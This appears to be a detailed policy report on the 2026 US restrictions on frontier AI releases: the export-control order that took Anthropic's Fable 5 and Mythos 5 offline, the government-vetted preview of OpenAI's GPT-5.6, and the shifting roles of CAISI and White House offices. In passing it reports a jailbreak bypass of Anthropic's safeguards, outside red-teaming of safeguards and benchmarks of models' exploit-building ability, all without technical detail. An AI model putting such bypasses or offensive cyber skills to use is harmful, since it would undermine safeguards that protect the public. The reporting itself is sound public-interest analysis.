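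It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Users receive answers to their questions, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter was also much broader than the regulation it cited, because it covered every foreign person, not only users linked to military intelligence in the listed countries.

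Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had great power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive in federal court in Washington. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Even a good legal argument could have taken months to win, which would have been of limited use to Anthropic while its main product was offline.

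### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but he did not explain what they would use them for. Officials who spoke anonymously complained more about Anthropic's behaviour, which one called "recklessness". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted another as telling Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort".

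Some officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June. Sources told Fox Business that the government had presented Fable 5 as its first test case. The officials' complaint is strange because participation was voluntary and the agencies had until 1 August to design the framework.

Kessler gave a different account in July, telling the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Officials may well have had earlier assessments of Mythos, but the letter came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, so the call probably made some difference.

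Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company said that the flaws the bypass exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

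The published evidence points against Fox Business's report that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and to show how one flaw could be exploited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

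### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross present. By the next day the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

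On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement for access to Mythos 5 by organisations on an attached list, Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began the same day. Officials therefore influenced both companies' lists of early users, but only Anthropic's was tied to an export-control order.

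| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Release to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Commerce allows access for organisations on Annex A |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations |

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to DW, which cites Reuters. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. After 30 June, the company was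 still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, the White House said that GPT-5.6 needed no permission.

### What OpenAI could infer

Both of Anthropic's models were still offline on 24 June, when Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick. OpenAI could see that even arguing with officials might harm its business. By its own account Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, yet it lost its best products for more than two weeks, shortly after filing confidentially to list its shares. Testing with the government before launch had not protected it. Starting with a short list of users was much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that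 customers already relied on.

Officials encouraged this inference. One told Axios on 13 June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. McGuire expected other developers to be asking, "what if this does happen to us?" Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without agencies' prior approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". GPT-5.6 was already on general release by then, so his remark cannot have influenced OpenAI's decision.

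Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI would have cooperated without Anthropic's example. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI described its limited preview as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case.

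OpenAI also had some reason to think the administration's quarrel was with Anthropic in particular. On 22 June, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that the new model met little political resistance.

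OpenAI's earlier work with officials did not necessarily involve a list of approved customers. OpenAI had also shown officials GPT-5.5 before its launch without agreeing to such a list, and Axios' source did not say that one was under discussion before 12 June. OpenAI was probably already cooperating for its own reasons, and the restriction on Anthropic's models then made the request for a list harder to refuse.

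## The request to OpenAI and how customers were approved

OpenAI and the administration had been discussing GPT-5.6 for about a month when the limited preview began. Axios reported that the talks included meetings between Altman and the White House in early June. Around that time, George Osborne, OpenAI's head of countries and a former British finance minister, said the company would comply with the order and let the government assess its models before release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*.

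OpenAI knew that it might have to release the model in stages, but Axios reported that the company did not expect to need government approval for each customer or to be limited to about 20 customers at launch. The earliest reported mention of customer-by-customer approval is in a memo that Altman sent on 25 June, the day before the preview.

### Wednesday 24 June

Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that Altman announced a limited preview for a small group of partners at a staff question-and-answer session on Wednesday and said the federal government had requested it. One of them said Altman called this the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible.

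Altman also talked to Lutnick that day, and accounts of what Lutnick wanted differ. Three outlets summarised The Information's reporting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* says Lutnick called after OpenAI had shared its plans for the limited release with senior officials, and warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* says he advised against even the limited launch until those agencies agreed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* says the warning was about a public release. Axios's own source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

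Gizmodo's version best fits the order of events. OpenAI had just told officials about a limited release, so the warning against moving forward was most likely about that release. If so, either the remaining agencies signed off within two days or Lutnick let the preview start without their approval. None of these outlets reported which happened.

It is also unclear whether Altman spoke to Lutnick before or after addressing the staff. The timing could matter because the people who described the staff session mentioned a small group of partners but not individual approval, which appears in the memo a day later. Officials may have added that condition in between, or The Information's sources may have left it out. Even if the condition was new on Thursday, it did not necessarily come from Lutnick, because ONCD and OSTP requested the limited release.

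### Thursday 25 June

In a memo on Thursday, reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government was "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. He also wrote that OpenAI had told the government the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", and that the company would work with officials and the rest of the industry on something more sustainable.

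The Information published its story the same day, and Axios then named the two White House offices. A White House spokesperson told The Information that the administration was working with AI companies on "shared approaches for addressing the challenges of scaling this technology". In that statement, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that officials were approving customers.

Altman's estimate turned out to be accurate. The general release came exactly two weeks after the memo.

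### Friday 26 June

On Friday OpenAI published its announcement, briefed reporters and opened the models to their first customers. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with a small group "at their request". At the briefing, executives said that the voluntary framework described in the order did not exist yet, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios reported that OpenAI also said the government knew of and supported its plans for a broad launch, barring any concerns from further testing.

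Altman was blunter on X, where he wrote, "I just dont like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in The Washington Post's *OpenAI says the U.S. government will vet users*. He added that he was confident "we will get to a better place".

In its announcement, OpenAI also gave a reason for the limited preview that had little to do with Washington. It said the limits of its own tests and the model's greater abilities were the reason for "stronger safeguards and a phased release". OpenAI may therefore have wanted a staged launch anyway, which would fit Axios' report that it had half expected one. But it had not planned for the government to take part in choosing the customers.

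### How a name got onto the list

The published accounts give this sequence:

1. Over about a month, OpenAI showed officials what the models could do and how it planned to release them.
2. ONCD and OSTP asked it to begin with a small group of customers.
3. OpenAI sent the government a list of the organisations it wanted to include.
4. The government gave feedback on the list. A White House official told The Washington Post that the administration signed off on it but excluded a handful of entities outside the United States.
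5. OpenAI gave the approved organisations access through its programming interface and Codex.
6. OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week.

OpenAI executives described the exchange of names and feedback at Friday's briefing. WIRED reported this, as did Roytburg and Nolan. The executives told WIRED that they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers. They may not have known the details or may have agreed not to disclose them.

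An applicant might see little of this process. Suppose OpenAI's list included an American bank, an American hospital group and a German engineering company. Officials object to the German company, so OpenAI drops it and opens accounts for the other two. The German company may never learn that it was on the list or that officials objected to it.

Altman's phrase "customer by customer" suggests that officials decided on each organisation separately, while the executives described a list. The two descriptions are compatible, since officials can go through a list name by name. No account specifies how many lists OpenAI sent, how long officials took to answer, or whether they explained their objections.

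Officials may have wanted to see customers' names in advance because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic over Mythos Preview. Anthropic had added organisations to a list that officials had already approved, including one they suspected of ties to China. Checking OpenAI's customers before any of them got access would have prevented this from happening again. No official has publicly given this reason, though the exclusion of foreign entities is consistent with it.

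### "Approving", "shared" and "feedback"

OpenAI and the White House described the government's role in noticeably different terms, depending on the audience.

| Speaker | Setting | Description of the government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Memo to staff, 25 June | "Approving access customer by customer" |
| OpenAI | Public announcement, 26 June | Partners' participation "has been shared with the government" |
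| OpenAI executives | Press briefing, 26 June | OpenAI sends names and the government gives feedback |
| Altman | Post on X, 26 June | "Picking the customers" |
| Unnamed White House official | The Washington Post, June | The administration signed off on a list but excluded a handful of foreign entities |
| Unnamed White House official | Axios, July | Decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" |

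OpenAI's public wording is accurate on any version of events, but it leaves out what officials did with the customers' names. The executives disclosed more at the briefing, though the feedback they described could have been advice that OpenAI was free to ignore. The best evidence that it was more than advice comes from the official who spoke to the Post, because an administration that had just promised a voluntary system had little reason to invent exclusions that made it look less voluntary.

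OpenAI proposed the names. On the available evidence, officials had something close to a veto over its choices and used it a few times. In none of these accounts did officials add an organisation that OpenAI had not put forward. "Picking the customers" therefore overstates the government's role, as does Tom's Hardware's description of a group "handpicked" by the government.

Press coverage sometimes made OpenAI sound more candid than it was. The Post reported that OpenAI had said in its announcement that the government would approve who got access, but the announcement does not use the word "approve". Roytburg and Nolan likewise wrote that the company said customers had to be cleared first. This may have come from the briefing, where the executives were more forthcoming.

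The White House's July statement to Axios is hard to reconcile with the official's June account. The choice of first customers is part of a release's scope. If the administration excluded organisations that OpenAI wanted to include, OpenAI did not make that choice alone. Both statements could be true if OpenAI was free to admit them anyway and decided not to, but there is no report that OpenAI tested whether it had that freedom.

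### Who the customers were

OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers when the preview began, the Associated Press noted. The announcement called them "trusted partners and organizations", a phrase that does not identify their industries.

Whether the preview served its purpose depends partly on who the 20 customers were. If they included the makers of widely used operating systems and browsers, those companies could have found and fixed flaws in software that millions of people use. If they were mostly large companies testing the model on their own products, other defenders would have gained little from the delay. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was much wider, and Anthropic named its 11 launch partners.

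Amazon is one of the few companies that press reports name in connection with the preview, though only as a distributor. Its Bedrock service lets businesses use models from several developers through their Amazon cloud accounts. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had told employees that 20 partners would get access and that Bedrock would be one way to get it. The Stack, also citing Bloomberg, wrote that the 20 partners had access through Bedrock, which suggests it was the only way. Quartz's version is more likely to be right, because OpenAI's announcement lists its own programming interface and Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) also described Bedrock as an additional way to use Sol.

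Customers who came through Bedrock would have used Amazon's systems, so Amazon presumably had to help keep everyone else out. It is not clear whether the 20 included Amazon itself or Cerebras, a chip company that OpenAI said would run Sol at high speed from July. OpenAI also planned to limit the high-speed service to select customers at first, but that was because of a shortage of capacity.

A few people had evidently used GPT-5.6 by the day of its general release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quoted Theo Browne, the chief executive of the chatbot platform T3 Chat, who praised Sol's ability to operate a computer and wrote that he started to "go insane" after losing access to the model. The investor Matt Shumer and Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, had also compared it with Fable 5. This does not prove that they or their companies were among the 20.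 Developers often give outsiders early versions of a model, and Browne did not say when his access began or why it ended. OpenAI may have cut off some of its early testers to comply with the government's request.

The Washington Post reported that there was no process for individual users to get access, which excluded security researchers who work alone. Some of them might have qualified for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's existing program for verified security professionals, but the Post described no such exception for GPT-5.6.

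OpenAI told reporters that it expected to admit more companies the following week, but it is unclear whether it did. When Axios reported the end of the restrictions on 7 July, it mentioned the initial group of government-approved entities but not a second group.

### Foreign organisations and foreign staff

The only refusals on record are those the White House official described to The Washington Post. The official did not name the entities, give their countries or explain the decision. The number refused, "a handful," is also vague. If it means four or five, and OpenAI did not replace them, the original list had about 25 names and the government turned down nearly a fifth of them.

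WIRED reported that OpenAI planned to include some international partners when it widened access the following week, so officials may not have barred foreign organisations in principle. They may have wanted more time to look into the organisations they excluded, or preferred to keep the first group American. It is also not known whether the partners OpenAI planned to add were the same ones officials had just excluded.

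In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected that early access to frontier models would go almost entirely to Americans and that this would be a big problem. Many businesses outside the United States rely on American models, and they would have to defend themselves against new hacking methods without the tools their American competitors had.

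None of the reports on GPT-5.6 describes a nationality rule for employees of OpenAI or its approved customers. By contrast, the restriction on Anthropic's models had covered foreign employees of American companies. OpenAI was also not under an export-control order, so it did not face the problem that had led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, provides a useful comparison because it put the terms in writing.

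| | GPT-5.6 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Official responsible | Not named | Howard Lutnick |
| Form of the decision | Feedback on OpenAI's list | Letter with the list attached |
| Legal power cited | None | Export controls |
| Foreign employees of listed organisations | No rule reported | Included in the permission |
| Later changes to the list | OpenAI planned to add customers | Lutnick could change it at any time |

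Anthropic was in a much worse position than OpenAI, but it at least knew who had made the decision and under what power.

### What nobody published

Neither OpenAI nor the government explained how an organisation could qualify, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described the eligibility criteria as unclear. Officials might have considered an organisation's ownership, security, importance to critical infrastructure or relations with the administration. The exclusions suggest that location counted, but this is an inference from one official's remark.

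Officials had no published deadline to respond to a proposed customer, and the preview had no fixed end date. OpenAI's "coming weeks" and Altman's "couple of weeks" were company forecasts. The government made its support for a wider launch depend on the results of further testing, and did not say publicly what result would lead it to ask for a longer delay.

The government did not publicly explain individual decisions or say who made them. ONCD and OSTP had made the request, and Lutnick had asked about agencies' approval of the model, but none of the reports establishes which office reviewed the customers. According to Roytburg and Nolan, critics worried that a system with no published criteria or appeal process would let the government discriminate between companies and leave those it rejected with no legal recourse.

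The secrecy also made it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a hospital network wanted GPT-5.6 to check its systems for flaws and did not get it, OpenAI might have left it off the list, officials might have objected, or the limit of about 20 might already have been reached. The hospital network could not tell which had happened, so it would not know whether to complain to OpenAI or to the White House. It is also unclear who set the limit. Axios listed it among the restrictions that OpenAI had not anticipated, which suggests that officials set it, but OpenAI did not say so in its announcement.

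Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, summed up her objection as "No law. No process. No oversight." The Associated Press quoted her as saying that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out". There was some process, in which OpenAI sent names and got answers, but outsiders could not check whether officials treated similar companies alike.

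Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quoted, called the new arrangement "CFIUS-but-for-API-access". CFIUS is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, and an API is a programming interface. In both cases officials screen each transaction, but the comparison makes the GPT-5.6 arrangement sound better than it is, because CFIUS works under a statute with deadlines for its reviews.

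### Why OpenAI agreed, and what it objected to

OpenAI's main stated reason for cooperating was that the preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman had told staff much the same on Wednesday. This makes sense only if refusing would have delayed the general release further. OpenAI did not explain how it would have, but Anthropic's two best models had been offline for two weeks, and Lutnick had just warned Altman about going ahead without agencies' approval. The Next Web interpreted OpenAI's cooperation as a way to avoid a more coercive outcome while keeping its freedom to object.

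OpenAI also wrote that it would use the time to work with the administration on the order's framework and on a "repeatable process for future model releases". A person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told WIRED that the company was unhappy about the delay and the approvals but believed they were temporary. OpenAI expects to release several more models, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials writing the procedure.

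The preview also had some practical value for OpenAI. The company asked customers for feedback on whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, so that it could reduce unnecessary refusals before the wider release. Outside experts would also keep trying to get past the safeguards. Roytburg and Nolan reported that this human testing was due to last two more weeks, almost exactly as long as the preview lasted. However, OpenAI could have done much of this work with a larger group, and 20 organisations will run into fewer problems than thousands would.

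OpenAI argued that the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the company's best models from people who needed them, including developers, businesses, "cyber defenders" and partners abroad. The point about defenders is the strongest, because the government was restricting the model for the sake of cybersecurity. A small company that maintains widely used software needs to find flaws in its code as much as a large bank does, but is less likely to be on a list of 20.

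OpenAI disliked having officials decide which businesses could buy its product, a decision it would rather make itself. It did not object to selective access as such. It already selected customers for its more permissive cybersecurity models, and it wrote in the same announcement that it was working on access "calibrated to the risk of a customer, user, or workload". In a CNBC interview on 9 July, Altman said it was good for the government to test new models and look for problems "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He expected the next release to go much more smoothly.

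Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, was harsher, writing on the day of the launch that federal AI policy had gone within weeks from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque". He had announced the week before that he would join OpenAI in July to work on policy, so he was no longer a disinterested critic.

The delay itself probably did little harm. Mowshowitz called the arrangement "maximally terrible" as a policy but thought the first few weeks of such a process were mostly harmless, because developers need some of that time for other work before a release. A staggered release also does not stop a company from training its next model. Mowshowitz put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly nine months, and a 13-day delay would shorten that by about 5%. Delays would do more harm if every release took months, or if officials kept some customers waiting long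 after others had started work.

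## Which agencies took part

Two White House offices, ONCD and OSTP, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the model. The 2 June order had put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the early-access system. Axios did not name any of those three in its accounts of the request and the general release, and there is no known report that they took part.

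### Who held each post

Sean Cairncross ran ONCD, Michael Kratsios ran OSTP, and Howard Lutnick was Commerce Secretary. Chris Fall became director of CAISI in April and resigned in July, so all four men were in office throughout the limited preview.

Cairncross had been National Cyber Director since August 2025, according to Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*. He came from jobs in the private sector and politics, and told senators at his confirmation hearing that he lacked a "technical background in cyber". Fall was more of a science administrator. He had been director of the Energy Department's Office of Science and acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

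Axios reported that Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became director of NIST on 30 June, during the preview. NIST is CAISI's parent body.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about CAISI on 26 June, the day the preview began. He sent copies to the officials the order had put in the lead, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and NSA director General Joshua Rudd. He also sent a copy to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose department includes CISA.

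### Assigned and reported roles

The second column of this table follows the text of the order in the Federal Register. The third gives journalists' reports about GPT-5.6. For example, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commerce Department signed off on the general release.

| Body | Role in the order | Reported role with GPT-5.6 | Source for the reported role |
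|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD | Advises on the framework and the threshold | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | Axios |
| OSTP | Its head advises on the framework and the threshold | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | Axios |
| Commerce Secretary | Advises on the framework through the director of NIST | Told Altman that all relevant parts of government should test and approve the model; his department signed off on the general release | Axios; Stan |
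| CAISI | None | Tested the model before the general release | Axios |
| NSA | Helps lead the design of the framework; its director decides the threshold | No part reported | None found |
| Treasury | Helps lead the design of the framework; forms the clearinghouse for software flaws | No part reported | None found |
| CISA | Helps lead the design of the framework; advises on the threshold | No part reported | None found |
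| White House chief of staff | Advises on the framework through the National Cyber Director | No part reported | None found |

Most of the third column relies on unnamed people who spoke to Axios. The entry for Commerce's sign-off has the weakest support. Stan relied on Axios for the account of the testing, and Axios' source attributed the "green light" to the administration rather than a particular department. The White House denies that anyone gave permission.

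Timing explains much of the mismatch. The lead agencies had until 1 August to finish their work, and there is no sign that the NSA's director had a threshold to apply to GPT-5.6 when the preview began. The order also told these agencies to build a system but assigned nobody to deal with a powerful model that arrived before the system was ready.

That left room for agencies that already had dealings with the companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had held two meetings in late April about the risks of advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In May, ONCD briefed developers on the planned order.

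But ONCD has little power of its own. Congress created it in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy across the government, and it has about 85 staff. Frazier cites John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who wrote early on that the law gave the director many responsibilities but few powers that the president did not already have. The director's influence therefore depends on the president's confidence. ONCD can ask a company to hold back a model but would struggle to force it to.

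Unlike ONCD, the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with OpenAI, through CAISI, and staff who could do the testing. It could also take a model off the market, as Lutnick had shown two weeks earlier with his letter to Anthropic. These powers probably gave the request from the two White House offices more weight.

The Anthropic dispute also raised Lutnick's standing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that he had once been out of favour for going off message in television interviews and not fully understanding his department's remit. After the letter, a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, had suggested two days earlier that the restriction on Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI. By 24 June Lutnick was talking to Altman about GPT-5.6, although the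 order made him only an adviser.

### Possible unreported roles

The NSA is the most likely of the three lead agencies to have had some part in the review. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) noted that in April the NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. CNN's Gold reported in August, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the NSA already worked with CAISI. CAISI's testing agreements let evaluators from other agencies take part, so NSA specialists could have examined GPT-5.6 alongside CAISI without reporters hearing of it. Lutnick reportedly wanted tests by "all relevant parts of the government", which also suggests that he had more than one agency in mind. However, Axios' source on the testing before the general release mentioned only CAISI.

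The Treasury could have had influence without testing anything. Tech Brew (2026) wrote in May that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had filled the role that David Sacks left in March, and described them as more security-minded than Sacks. During the Anthropic dispute, they pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring its models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They may have intervened in the same way over GPT-5.6, but nobody has reported that they did. There is no similar indirect evidence for CISA.

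### The rivalry over who reviews models

The departments' dispute over testing, which had slowed the drafting of the order, was already affecting CAISI in May. ONCD had been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI models that federal, state and local governments use. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, citing Reuters, reported that CAISI's 5 May announcement of new testing agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by the following Monday.

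The department gave no public explanation. Gold's sources later said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign. They also said the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. That seems inconsistent with Axios' report that Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June, during the Anthropic dispute. Gold did not date the instruction, so it may have lapsed by then, or it may have covered only some meetings.

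Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, which has cybersecurity expertise and access to secret intelligence. The order had also already let the NSA's director decide the threshold. Others told Gold that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. But CAISI had less than $15 million a year, while Transformer put the funding of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), at almost six times as much.

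Senator Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with the NSA handling national security threats and CAISI supporting outside researchers and companies. This division would suit a model like GPT-5.6, since only some tests need classified information, but it would not settle who decides when the two agencies disagree.

ONCD had a rivalry with the Treasury as well as with Commerce. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told Axios that both men were "working closely together".

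Lutnick may also have given the White House a role in managing CAISI himself. In October, Reuters summarised a report by The Information that he had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit about six months earlier. The claim came from a senior Commerce official, who had an interest in making the department look cooperative. If the claim is right, the heads of the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 also had a say in running the unit that tested it. Budd's letter fits this account, because he addressed his request about CAISI to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied in Lutnick.

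### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while agencies carried out the order, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

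The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It described the order as a win for both Bessent and Cairncross. Some officials objected that CAISI was already doing the work the order gave to a new group.

Implementing the order did not obviously require a pause, since it calls for a classified benchmark but does not forbid CAISI from publishing other evaluations. Officials could argue for leaving out some details of which attacks a new model can carry out, because those details would help attackers too, but that is a much weaker reason to publish nothing. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

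During the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart still published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July. Three weeks later Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its 2025 AI Action Plan to study them and publish "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why the administration had blocked CAISI's assessment reports, and requested an answer by 1 September.

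### What the public could learn about GPT-5.6

The public learned some of CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's safety report. Transformer wrote that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing worth listing, it may still have been testing when OpenAI wrote the report, or the government may not have wanted its findings printed. Whatever the reason, outsiders could not use CAISI's results to judge whether the limited preview was necessary or whether officials had good grounds for ending it.

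Both CAISI evaluations that Budd cited were of DeepSeek's models, so CAISI might not have published a separate report on GPT-5.6 even without the instruction to stop.

Outsiders could work out little from what CAISI did publish, such as its evaluation of Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. GPT-5.6 had been on general release for two weeks and may have been among those models, but the assessment gives only their combined average, so readers could not tell whether GPT-5.6 was more dangerous than Mythos 5 or much less so.

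Accounts also differ on how much CAISI's work mattered to the officials who saw it. Transformer described CAISI as only "peripherally involved" in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had made CAISI's work one of the main ways to tell which models marked a real jump in ability. Both accounts can be true, because CAISI can supply the measurements while other people decide how to act on them. Transformer noted that neither the government nor the AI companies are legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

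### CAISI after the preview

Fall resigned less than two weeks after the general release, and Raman became acting director. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced out both Fall and Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had led CAISI for four days in April. The evidence that Burns was forced out is much stronger, since Axios reported that Fall resigned.

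Control then shifted further towards the White House. Reuters reported that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials there, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ONCD also came to answer for the voluntary framework, although the order had given it only an advisory role. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD wrote to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project to refuse it key documents about the framework, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September after a lawsuit.

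In November two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that some critics feared the White House might alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could raise CAISI's profile and perhaps its funding. CAISI still had no permanent director.

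## The model's hacking ability, the government's tests and the release of 9 July

Axios reported that GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request. That term could refer to either Mythos Preview or the newer Mythos 5. OpenAI's announcement compared Sol with Mythos Preview. Published test results support that comparison fairly well, but the only evidence on Mythos 5 is a single score.

### Building attacks from known flaws

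OpenAI based its comparison on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model tries to build an exploit from the faulty code, the later fix and a short description of the bug, but gets no demonstration of it.

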